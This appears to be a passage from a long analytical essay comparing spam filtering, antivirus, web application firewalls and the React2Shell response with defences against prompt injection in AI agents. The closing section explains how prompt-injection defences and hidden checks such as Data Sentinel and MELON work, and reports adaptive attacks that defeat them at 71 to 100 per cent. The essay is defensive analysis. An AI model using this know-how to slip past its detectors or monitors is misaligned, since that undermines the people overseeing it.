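That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues had also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Gmail put about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through one in 760. They caution against ranking the services on a single campaign. Still, four years after Gates's forecast, people with accounts at the big free providers were seeing almost none of the campaign's messages.

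Filtering had not put spammers out of business. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day, and they think filtering had pushed the number up because senders needed more messages to make each sale. But filtering had made the business precarious. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send, about nine times what it would have earned. The researchers suspect that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid nobody for delivery. If so, the profit margin may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt the business. The researchers are speculating, but their account fits the earlier argument that a filter can make bulk attacks unprofitable without stopping every message.

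*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. Filters were expensive, but they made email usable, and Rao and Reiley add that the harm would have been much greater if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

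A missed message could also do harm. Two other Storm campaigns tried to persuade people to run a malicious program, which Kanich and colleagues had replaced with a harmless one. The replacement ran on 541 computers after about 124 million messages, or one computer for every 229,000 messages. That was roughly fifty times the rate for pharmacy orders. The real program could have added each of those computers to Storm and used it to send spam.

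### The banks behind the advertisements

Spam filters examine messages, which spammers can keep rewording. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of the business that was harder for spammers to replace. Over three months in 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and traced the companies behind the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than a hundred orders, and for 76 of these they could identify the bank that took the payment for the seller. Only 13 banks took these payments, and three of them handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised.

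A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Arranging a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the listed banks, and investigators could keep the list current with a modest number of test purchases. This would have reduced spammers' income however they worded their messages. The defence would still be partial, because sellers could look for other banks, but changing banks is much harder than rewording a message.

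### The fraud that filters miss

Graham thought spammers would struggle to imitate ordinary mail, because spam is mostly sales pitches and most people's mail is not. This difficulty does not apply to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim deals with at work, such as a manager or supplier, or takes over that person's account, and asks for a payment. The request may be a single message with no link or advertising, much like the genuine requests an accounts department receives every day.

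Victims of business email compromise reported losing almost $3.05 billion in 2025, most of it by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded larger losses only for investment fraud, at $8.6 billion. Alston Privacy reports that total cybercrime losses reported that year passed $20 billion for the first time.

These figures cover only reported losses. They do not show how many of the messages had passed through a filter, or how much larger the losses would have been without filters. But $3 billion is about fifteen times what Rao and Reiley estimated all the world's spam advertisers were taking in more than a decade earlier. A filter can stop nearly all unwanted messages and still miss much of the most expensive fraud. OpenAI has compared prompt injection with online scams, and this kind of fraud is a closer parallel than bulk spam.

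### When an agent reads the mail

Filtering made email usable largely because spammers need enormous volume to make any money and because a missed spam message usually takes its reader only a second or two to deal with. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a miss does little harm when they called a single missed spam "a relatively insignificant event". That assumption still holds for an AI agent that can only sort messages into folders, but not for one that can make payments or forward documents.

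In their game, the threshold for blocking a message depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. If the filter loses 1 point for a missed spam, loses 10 for blocking a legitimate message and gains 1 for a correct decision, it should block a message only when spam is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely as legitimate mail, a probability above about 85 per cent. If the mail goes to an agent with access to a bank account, and the penalty for a missed attack is 1,000 points, the ratio becomes (1 + 10)/(1 + 1,000), or 0.011, and the filter should block any message with more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of being an attack. It would then block a great deal of ordinary mail, which Graham had designed his filter to avoid. A filter that has worked well for human readers is therefore probably too lenient for such an agent.

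Another reason missed spam did little harm is that readers could still decide not to buy. Only 28 of the 10,522 visits to the copied pharmacy site led to an attempt to buy. An agent that acts without asking anyone removes this last human check.

An attacker also doesn't need much volume if agents are easier to persuade than people. Storm's owners needed 12.4 million messages for each order. On the benchmark mentioned earlier, a single attempt against Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, or once in 500, which is about 25,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rate elsewhere and most of Storm's messages never reached a reader. Still, a few hundred messages might be enough, and so few could easily escape the blacklists that mail providers use against bulk senders.

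Banks would also have less power over these attackers. Someone who steals money through an agent still needs an account to receive it, but stealing confidential documents requires only an address the agent can send them to.

Spam filters also had millions of people correcting them. In Graham's design, every user has a second delete button for spam, and each press gives the filter another example to learn from. But when an AI agent obeys hidden text in an email, its owner may never see the text and so cannot report it.

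## What did antivirus software achieve?

A reader can ignore a message that a spam filter misses, but a malicious program that antivirus software misses may run with all the user's rights, and the computer's owner may never know. Antivirus makers also faced an enormous number of variants. The German laboratory AV-Test received about 330,000 unique samples of malicious software, or malware, in 2005 and almost 5.5 million in 2007, according to eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Industry Tries to Save Itself*. A product that recognised 99 per cent of the 2007 samples would have missed about 55,000.

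### Three ways to recognise malware

The oldest method is signature matching. An analyst finds a pattern of code that occurs in a malicious program but not in legitimate ones, and the antivirus maker sends the pattern to customers, whose software searches files for it. This causes few false alarms, but it works only on malware that somebody has already analysed. Morgenstern and Marx (2007) point out in *Testing of "Dynamic Detection"* that customers have no protection against a new program until its signature arrives.

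Heuristic detection looks for features that many malicious programs share, such as code that disguises itself. It can catch a program that nobody has analysed, but some legitimate programs have the same features, so it raises more false alarms than signature matching. Both methods examine a file without running it.

Antivirus software with behaviour monitoring watches programs as they run. If a program starts encrypting hundreds of documents, the software can stop it regardless of how the program was written, though some of the documents may already be lost by then.

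### Why no detector can be perfect

In November 1983, Fred Cohen spent eight hours writing an experimental virus for a shared Unix computer. In each of five trials, the virus gave him full control of the system in under an hour, and the administrators then banned further experiments. Cohen later proved in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no program can identify every virus without error.

He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof starts by assuming that a perfect detector exists and shows that this leads to a contradiction:

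1. Suppose that a program D can examine any other program and always correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Since D is a program, an attacker can build it into a new program, C. When C starts, it runs D on C itself.
3. If D answers "virus", C does nothing more. It never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.
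5. D gives the wrong answer about C in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Monitoring a program's behaviour can't detect viruses perfectly either. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into software. A compiler meets his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself, but it does this only when someone gives it a particular text. To know in advance whether a text will set off an infection, a monitor would have to judge the text by its appearance, which the proof showed can't be done perfectly.

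The proof shows that every detector is wrong about some program, but not how often a detector will be wrong about the programs people encounter. A detector can catch every virus if its owner tolerates enough false alarms, since one that blocks all programs will also block C.

Cohen recognised that an imperfect detector could be useful. His sample virus marked infected files with the digits 1234567, so a simple check could find it, but an attacker could defeat the check by dropping the 7. He suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number of others. Evans (2017) likewise writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless".

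Stopping computer users from sharing any programs or data would completely prevent viruses from spreading between them, but Cohen thought this unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

### Fifty laptops in Montreal

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of antivirus software in ordinary use, modelled on medical trials. The researchers sold 50 people identical laptops at a reduced price, all running the same Trend Micro antivirus product, and asked them to use the machines normally for four months. Every month they checked each laptop for anything the product had missed. Trend Micro paid for part of the study.

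The product blocked 95 different threats on 19 laptops, and the researchers found threats it had missed on ten laptops. In a later analysis, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018), Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues counted 20 missed threats. Twelve were unwanted programs and seven were adware, which displays advertisements. The last was a fake antivirus product that closed every application except web browsers and asked for payment details.

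The real product therefore stopped 95 of 115 threats, or 83 per cent. Leaving out the twelve unwanted programs raises the figure to 92 per cent. Two laboratories gave the same product 98 and 99 per cent for the same period. It therefore missed 1 or 2 per cent of threats in the laboratory, and 8 or 17 per cent in use, depending on whether unwanted programs count as threats. The sample of users was small, and a single participant accounted for 28 of the 95 blocked threats. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have overlooked some malware and that some detections may have been false alarms.

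The 2013 paper concludes that at least 38 per cent of users would have been infected without antivirus software. That conclusion is too strong, because the study had no group without the software. Some of the blocked files may have been harmless, and others might never have run.

The participants were poor judges of whether the product had failed. In seven of 15 reports connected with missed threats, the user had noticed nothing strange. People with a missed threat rated their protection at 7.1 out of 10 on average, against 7.8 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. Users who don't notice a failure have no reason to lower their opinion of the software, so false confidence can persist.

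### Do protected computers have fewer infections?

Microsoft had far more data from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which runs on hundreds of millions of Windows computers. The tool removes certain common kinds of malware and, if the owner has agreed, reports whether the computer has working antivirus software. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 14* (Alyias, Batchelder and colleagues, 2013) used these reports to compare infection rates on protected and unprotected computers in the second half of 2012. Each month, the tool cleaned 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers it scanned and 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones. On average, unprotected computers were 5.5 times as likely to report an infection.

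Alyias and colleagues conclude that antivirus software can reduce infections by more than 80 per cent. This assumes that the software explains the whole difference in infections between protected and unprotected computers, which their own report gives reasons to doubt. Some malware switches antivirus software off, so an infection can be the reason a computer is unprotected. Some people also disable protection to run pirated software, and they would probably pick up more malware than average even with protection.

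On Windows 8, unprotected computers were 16.2 times as likely to be infected as protected ones. Alyias and colleagues suggest that protection was especially effective on that system. But Windows 8 came with antivirus software switched on, and they acknowledge that many owners of unprotected machines may have turned it off deliberately. If those owners were unusually reckless, their behaviour could have produced the same result.

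The ratio also depended on what malware was circulating. It was 14.0 in Georgia but only 1.6 in Korea, where two malware families were spreading about equally on protected and unprotected machines. Microsoft's tool looks only for selected common families, so its reports give little information about rare or specially written malware.

Expired antivirus software allows a somewhat fairer comparison. Many new computers come with a free trial, and when it ends the software keeps running but receives no updates, as Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* explains. The owner has not necessarily disabled anything or tried to run pirated software. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives these infection rates for Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside managed company networks:

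| Antivirus software | Infected |
|---|---|
| Up to date | 0.6% |
| Expired | 2.2% |
| None | 2.4% |

Computers with expired antivirus software were nearly four times as likely to be infected as those with current software, and almost as likely as those with none. This is what you would expect if most of the benefit comes from keeping up with new malware. But people who ignore renewal notices may also neglect other updates, so their habits may explain part of the difference.

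Some evidence suggests that habits matter less than one might think. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report that a 2011 study of home users' internet traffic, by Maier and colleagues, found little connection between keeping software updated and avoiding risky sites. Protected users might even take more risks because they feel safe, in which case Microsoft's ratio would understate the software's effect. Antivirus software probably prevents a large share of common infections, but neither the ratio of 5.5 nor the figure of 80 per cent measures that share. A trial that randomly assigned some people to go without the software could measure it.

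### How laboratories score antivirus products

For years, laboratories mostly used static tests. They had each product scan a stored collection of known malware and reported the share it detected. In AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2016* (2016), each of the 19 products detected between 99.0 and 99.9 per cent of 122,856 samples.

Many tests drew on the WildList, a list of malware that security professionals had seen in circulation. To earn the VB100 award, a product had to block every file on the list, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2017). Harley and Lee's *Call of the WildList* sets out the usual objections. New malware took a long time to reach the list, which covered only programs that copy themselves, by then a small part of the problem. Participating vendors could also obtain the test files.

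A high test score showed that a product recognised malware its maker had already had time to study. It gave little indication of how well the product handled malware on the day of its release, when customers were most exposed. Static tests could also underrate a product, because they didn't run the files and so gave behaviour monitoring nothing to detect.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of vendors and testers, encouraged laboratories to run live malware instead. The guidance it adopted in October 2008, republished as AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), recommends fresh samples from many families, delivered to real computers the way they would reach a victim. It also advises testers to confirm that each sample does something malicious, to install and run ordinary programs to check for false alarms, and to repeat the test over time with new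 samples, for example every day for a month.

Testers who run live malware must also decide what counts as success. AMTSO notes that a product may block a program that has already stolen personal information. Some products ask the user what to do, and in AV-Comparatives' *Real World Protection Test March June 2014* (2014), the testers always chose "Allow". If the product protected the computer anyway, they counted the malware as blocked. If the computer was compromised, they recorded the result as dependent on the user.

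The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) changed what good testers do, but it couldn't stop misleading tests. In *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017), Harley, who worked for the antivirus vendor ESET, describes complaints that one company had demonstrated its product against rival products with key protections switched off. He adds that AMTSO membership doesn't certify a laboratory or its tests.

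Even careful laboratory tests don't account for differences between users. Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues compared products using data from Microsoft's tools and found that the rankings changed with users' age, gender and socio-economic status. The product with the best average score may therefore not be the best one for a particular customer. Tests that replay known attacks against AI defences have the same weakness as the old static antivirus tests.

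### What "antivirus is dead" meant

In May 2014, Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, the maker of Norton Antivirus, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". He estimated that it caught 45 per cent of cyberattacks, according to The Independent's *'Antivirus is dead' says maker of Norton software suite*. That is far below the laboratory scores and the 83 per cent figure from Montreal.

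The figures are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. Laboratories count samples from a collection, while the Montreal researchers counted what 50 ordinary users encountered. A company may also face intruders who are targeting it specifically. After a break-in at the *New York Times*, eWeek's *Antivirus Software Not So Useless as People Say* cited the security firm Mandiant's finding that antivirus products had detected only 24 per cent of the malware in similar incidents. Such attackers have time to test their malware on the major products first and change it until it gets through.

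Antivirus software still brought in 40 per cent of Symantec's revenue, according to PBS, so it was not dead as a business. Dye's opinion was not new either. Hackett (2014) wrote in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* that most security specialists thought antivirus had lost its primacy seven or eight years earlier.

People gradually stopped thinking of antivirus as a separate purchase that could protect a computer by itself. Microsoft had already built antivirus into Windows 8. In late 2012, only 7 to 8 per cent of Windows 8 computers lacked current protection, compared with 24 per cent of all the Windows computers that Microsoft's tool scanned. Microsoft's *New infection rate data for unprotected computers* explains that the built-in software turns on automatically whenever no other antivirus program is running.

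Companies increasingly added endpoint detection and response software, which records what happens on each computer so that staff can find intruders the antivirus software missed and cut off the affected machines. Symantec was also shifting from protection towards detecting and responding to attacks, according to ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead*. The new products still had to recognise suspicious activity, but their buyers were now planning for some attacks to succeed.

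### When the security product causes the harm

A flaw in antivirus software can be worse than a flaw in an ordinary program, because antivirus software has to open files from strangers and usually has extensive control over the computer. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, disclosed serious flaws in the engine that Symantec and Norton products used to scan files. An attacker could take over a computer by emailing its user a malicious file, even if nobody opened the message, because the antivirus software opened the file to inspect it. The following year, Ormandy and a colleague, Natalie Silvanovich, found a comparable flaw in Microsoft's built-in antivirus engine. Both companies issued fixes.

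A security product can also do great damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software recognise new attack techniques. The update made the software look for a twenty-first piece of data in a list of twenty. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

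This risk is hard to avoid in a defence that works by recognising attacks. Judging by the figures for expired antivirus software, such a defence quickly loses its value without updates, but any rapid update to millions of computers could break them all at once. Vendors can reduce the danger by sending an update to a small group first, although this leaves everyone else exposed to new attacks for longer.

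### Relying on an average

In Montreal, the antivirus product stopped 83 per cent of threats. But of the 23 people whose laptops encountered any threat, ten had at least one that got through.

As with the shop and the investment company, whether the average is good enough depends on how much damage one failure can do. A business with a thousand office computers can wipe and reinstall any that become infected. It can't accept an infection as readily on the computer that runs the payroll or can delete its backups, especially as an attacker may have tested the malware against the antivirus product it uses.

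A business should have antivirus software on its computers, but it also needs a way to limit the damage from attacks the software misses. Ransomware, for example, encrypts files and demands payment. If the business keeps a copy of its files where no infected machine can alter them, it can restore them after such an attack, even if no antivirus product would have recognised the ransomware.

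## What happened when rules accepted web application firewalls in place of repair?

A business can't stop strangers from writing malware, but it can often repair the flaws in its own website. Many businesses have put a filter in front of the flawed site instead, and the payment card industry's security rules came to accept this as an alternative to reviewing the code.

### A filter in front of flawed code

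A web application firewall inspects each request to a website before the site's own software receives it. According to *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025), each of its rules usually specifies a part of the request to check, a pattern to look for there, and an action to take if the pattern matches. One rule might block any request whose search box contains the SQL command for deleting a table. Firewalls usually come with a large set of rules, most often based on a free set from OWASP.

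The firewall doesn't change the website's code, so a site with an SQL injection flaw remains open to any attack that the firewall's rules don't catch. Parameterised queries would remove the flaw, but somebody has to find every vulnerable query, rewrite it, test the site and release the new version.

Virtual patching means adding a firewall rule that blocks attacks on one known flaw until developers repair it. Eng (2008), in *WAF Better Than Code Review?*, points out that the repair can then wait for the next scheduled release. WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013) covers thousands of customer sites that the company tested. The customers had repaired 61 per cent of the serious flaws, taking 193 days on average. They had repaired only 57 per cent of the SQL injection flaws, even though SQL injection has a complete fix. A virtual patch may therefore have to block attacks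 for six months, or indefinitely if developers never repair the flaw.

### Review the code or buy a firewall

The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies, writes the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. Investigations had shown that thieves often reached card data through a web application, particularly by SQL injection. From 30 June 2008, Requirement 6.6 of the standard required businesses either to have a specialist organisation review all the custom code in these applications for common vulnerabilities or to install a web application firewall in front of them.

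The PCI Security Standards Council did not argue that a firewall was as good as sound code. Its *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) describes using both reviews and a firewall as ideal, but concedes that this might be too costly and complex. It adds that testing an application can protect it at least as well as a firewall if the business fixes the flaws before the application goes online. Under a separate requirement, a business with a firewall still had to develop its software securely. It also had to configure and monitor the firewall properly.

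Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, said he would love to see everyone review their source code, but "that's not going to happen". In InternetNews' *The Tangled Web of PCI Compliance*, he recommended firewalls for off-the-shelf software. This was reasonable, since a shop that buys its software usually can't rewrite it.

Eng, whose employer Veracode sells code analysis, called the firewall a "band-aid" and the rule an easy way out. He also predicted that very few companies would set their firewalls strictly enough to catch unknown attacks, because nobody wanted to block real customers. In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, Ristic (2008) gave a similar warning, although he made a living from these firewalls and expected the rule to increase sales. He worried that businesses would choose a firewall only as the "less ugly choice", install it to satisfy the auditor and then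 not actively use it.

Critics also disagreed about whether repair alone was realistic. Rich Mogull (2008), in *The Good (Yes, Good) And Bad Of PCI*, objected that the rule made review and firewalls look like substitutes when they solve different problems, but he accepted that businesses could not do both by the deadline. Andre Gironda argued in the comments that time spent installing a firewall would be better spent on the causes of the flaws. Mogull replied that there were too many old vulnerabilities and too many chances for human error, so businesses should "shield then patch".

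### What businesses did

Some people apparently read the rule as permission to neglect their code. SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* describes considerable confusion over whether businesses with a firewall still needed to develop secure applications. Dobbins (2010), a network engineer, wrote on a mailing list that no business would let outsiders review its code, so the choice "defaults to" a firewall. He overlooked the Council's guidance, which by then also allowed automated scanning and testing by a business's own qualified staff.

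WhiteHat looked for an effect on repairs by matching survey answers from 76 organisations with its own test results. The 55 per cent that had a web application firewall had 11 per cent more vulnerabilities than the rest, took 8 per cent longer to repair them and had a 7 per cent lower repair rate. WhiteHat offers two explanations, and the figures fit both. A firewall may make its owners feel safe enough to postpone repairs, or the organisations with the worst websites may be the most likely to buy one.

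Other results from the survey show that the comparison can prove little. Organisations that analysed their source code for flaws also had more vulnerabilities and repaired them more slowly, although analysing code does not create flaws. Those that had suffered a breach had 51 per cent fewer vulnerabilities, perhaps because the breach had frightened them into making repairs. With only 76 organisations, differences of around 10 per cent could also be due to chance.

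The survey gives a different reason to worry about the rule, which is that it can take money away from repairs even if nobody overestimates the firewall. Organisations named compliance as their main reason both for repairing vulnerabilities and for leaving them unrepaired. According to WhiteHat, once they had paid for what the rules required, they often had no money left for anything more effective.

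Some evidence also supports the prediction that businesses would be reluctant to block requests. A Ponemon Institute survey, which the network equipment maker Juniper published on its website, found that organisations often set these firewalls only to monitor traffic because they worried about false positives.

### Version 4 makes the automated defence compulsory

The Council later ended the choice, but not as Eng had wanted. Version 4 of the standard renumbered requirement 6.6 as 6.4.1 and added requirement 6.4.2, which obliged businesses to have an automated defence. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) states that the new requirement "removes the option" of reviewing the application instead. It became compulsory after 31 March 2025.

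The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) still requires businesses to develop their own software securely and to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of release. But 6.4.2 omits the condition, in 6.4.1's review option, that businesses correct every vulnerability the review found.

Under 6.4.2, the defence may block attacks or raise an alert that staff investigate immediately. An alert may come too late if the attacker needs only one request. To check compliance, an assessor looks at the firewall's settings and logs and interviews the staff responsible. These checks can show that a firewall is running and up to date, but not what share of attacks it would stop.

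### 1,207 ways past the firewall

Akhavani and colleagues tested five popular firewalls with their default settings. They started with simple attacks that every firewall blocked. A program then generated 373,670 variations of the requests carrying them, leaving the attacks unchanged, and sent these through the firewalls to websites built with common software. The researchers counted a bypass only if the website's software could also read the attack. They estimate that without this check they could have wrongly counted more than half of the altered requests as bypasses, because firewalls tend to let through malformed requests that no website can use.

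Removing duplicates left 1,207 distinct bypasses. These worked against the firewalls from Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google and the open-source ModSecurity, but not against Amazon's. Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 would not give a meaningful attack success rate, because many successful requests were duplicates and the program was searching for weaknesses rather than imitating ordinary attackers.

Google responded to the results by paying a reward and classing the problem as "insecure by default". Cloudflare began work on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules. Akhavani and colleagues warn that firewall users "may falsely believe they are protected". Their experiment is evidence that such a belief would be false, but they did not ask any users what they believed.

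They also built a tool that makes each request conform strictly to published web standards before it reaches the firewall. When tested on 63 of the bypasses, the tool rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The tool covers only one of the three data formats in the study, but it shows that better engineering can block a whole group of bypasses at once.

### React2Shell

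React is a popular toolkit for building websites. On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in its server software to Meta. An attacker could run any program on a vulnerable server by sending it a single request, without logging in. The React team (2025) had a fix by 1 December and spent two days testing it with hosting companies. On 3 December it published the fix and disclosed the flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10.0 and soon became known as React2Shell.

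The hosting companies used those days to prepare, and every major platform had protections in place by the time of the announcement, according to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*. So even website owners who had never heard of the flaw had some protection from the start. The React team still told them not to depend on it and to update immediately.

The advice was sound, because the first bypass was found the same day. sylvie, Davidson's research partner, recounts that Cloudflare's rules initially blocked the pair's working attack. After about ten hours of trying other approaches, sylvie found a way through and reported it to Cloudflare that night. Other people published a working attack about 30 hours after the disclosure. sylvie suspects that Amazon unintentionally helped them by publishing its firewall rules, which showed what an attack had to contain.

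Vercel then offered $50,000 for each new way past its own firewall. It received 156 reports from 116 researchers and paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques, though sylvie counts 23. In the first 48 hours Vercel updated its rules 20 times, and its average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes.

Bypasses by researchers do not show how often criminals got through. In early December, the security company Miggo's page about the flaw, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, reported that attackers were bypassing major vendors' rules, but gave no numbers. Vercel's firewall blocked over six million attempts in the following weeks, and Vercel judges that very few got past it. Vercel has an unusually good basis for this judgment because it had added a safeguard inside the running websites that stops them from executing code the way the attack requires and raises an alarm whenever an attack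 reaches it.

That evidence may not cover the first days. On 4 December, sylvie got past the firewall of a Vercel-hosted site and found that the attack worked, although Vercel's staff had said the platform had further protection. Vercel's chief executive had also claimed that the firewall completely protected vulnerable sites. A customer who believed this had less reason to update quickly, but sylvie does not identify anyone who delayed for that reason.

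The code fix held up better than the firewall rules. Researchers studying the fix found two more flaws, one that could freeze a server and another that could expose its source code. The first repair for the freezing flaw was incomplete and needed another update. But Vercel's *React Server Components security update* reports that none of these problems let an attacker run programs on the server.

| | Firewall rules | Code fix |
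|---|---|---|
| Available | Before the disclosure | On the day of the disclosure |
| Who had to act | The hosting company | Every website owner |
| Ways round it | At least 20 at Vercel alone | None reported that let attackers run programs |
| Further work | 20 updates in 48 hours at Vercel | Updates for related, less serious flaws |

The rules reached many more websites on the first day than the fix did, but the fix gave much stronger protection to the sites that installed it. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the company gave its rules to both free and paying customers, and requests matched them 582 million times in under nine days. Many of those requests came from scanning tools, so the figure is not a count of prevented break-ins. Cloudflare, which sells firewalls, still told customers that network protection "is not a substitute for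 remediation at the source".

Working so fast led to an outage. On 5 December Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect more React users. But an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that this triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the error affected websites behind 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. As with the CrowdStrike update, the danger came from changing a defence everywhere at once. The rule that blocked React2Shell did not cause the outage.

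### Is an AI guardrail like a web application firewall?

In *Beyond guardrails* (2026), the software company Red Hat compares AI guardrails to web application firewalls. The guardrails it discusses are filters, usually a separate language model, that screen what enters and leaves an AI system. Red Hat considers web application firewalls useful for applications that nobody can properly secure, but "at best a safety net", and thinks much the same of guardrails.

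Web application firewalls and AI guardrails fail in similar ways. The bypasses in *WAFFLED* worked because the firewall and the website interpreted the same request differently. Red Hat describes a similar mismatch in AI systems. A guardrail has to be quick, so it often uses a smaller model, which can miss an instruction that the main model recognizes and follows. But web standards define how software should read a request, and Akhavani and colleagues could build a tool to enforce them, whereas no standard gives every English sentence a single correct reading.

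A virtual patch also has a much narrower job than a guardrail. Vercel's engineers were defending against one flaw, and every attack they knew of needed a particular feature of the programming language. Most reports of bypasses came within a day, and few came after two days. A prompt injection needs no particular feature or phrase, so there is less reason to expect new bypasses to dwindle.

The biggest difference is how long the filter has to last. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter each week, independently of other weeks. Over the four weeks it might take to install an update, the chance of a breach is about 4 per cent. Over WhiteHat's average of 193 days it is 24 per cent, and over five years it is 93 per cent. A website owner can end the exposure by installing the React fix, but the owner of an AI agent can't do the same because no complete fix for prompt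 injection exists.

Red Hat's exception for applications that nobody can properly secure therefore covers every application that gives a language model untrusted text. Because no fix exists, owners have a reason to use a guardrail, but also a reason not to treat it as a virtual patch. If a rule let AI deployers choose between filtering and repair, as requirement 6.6 did for websites, filtering would in practice be their only option.

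Vercel's other safeguard is a more useful model for AI systems. It took away an ability that the attack needed and legitimate websites did not use, so it did not have to recognise an attack. The owner of an AI agent that only summarises email could likewise remove the agent's ability to send email.

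## How well do AI defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Years before anyone attacked AI agents, researchers were attacking image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers published many defences, but others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained some of these failures. The standard attacks calculated which small change would most increase the classifier's error. Some defences disrupted this calculation, so the attacks failed in the designers' tests, but attackers could still find harmful changes by searching in another way.

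### How the defences work

The easiest defences to add to a language model change only its input text, so any deployer can use them. Spotlighting separates the user's request from outside material with special markers and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Neither defence can force the model to act on the markers or the repeated request.

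Other defences train the model to ignore planted instructions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer takes an ordinary request with an attached document and plants an unrelated instruction in the document. Before this training, the model writes one answer to the original request and another to the planted instruction. Training then makes the model more likely to give the first answer, and less likely to give the second, when the document contains the planted instruction. Outside text also gets its own message type, and well-written software stops it from escaping into another type. But text inside that message can still trick the model into treating it as trusted.

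A detector is the kind of guardrail that Red Hat compares to a web application firewall. The system withholds any text that the detector classifies as unsafe. Many detectors are small language models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Like a spam filter, a detector learns what earlier attacks looked like.

Some detectors instead rely on a check that is meant to be secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the document. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent attempts the same action both times, the action probably came from the document, not the user.

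### Twelve defences, tested again

An attacker can study a defence after its designer has settled on it, which gives "The Attacker Moves Second" its title. The paper, by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examines twelve published defences of the kinds described above. Earlier papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for at least seven of them, usually from static tests or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

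The researchers kept each defence's original test where they could but changed the attacker. For each defence, they picked whichever of three automated methods they thought most likely to work. All three try an attack, score the result and use the score to choose the next attempt. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
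|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

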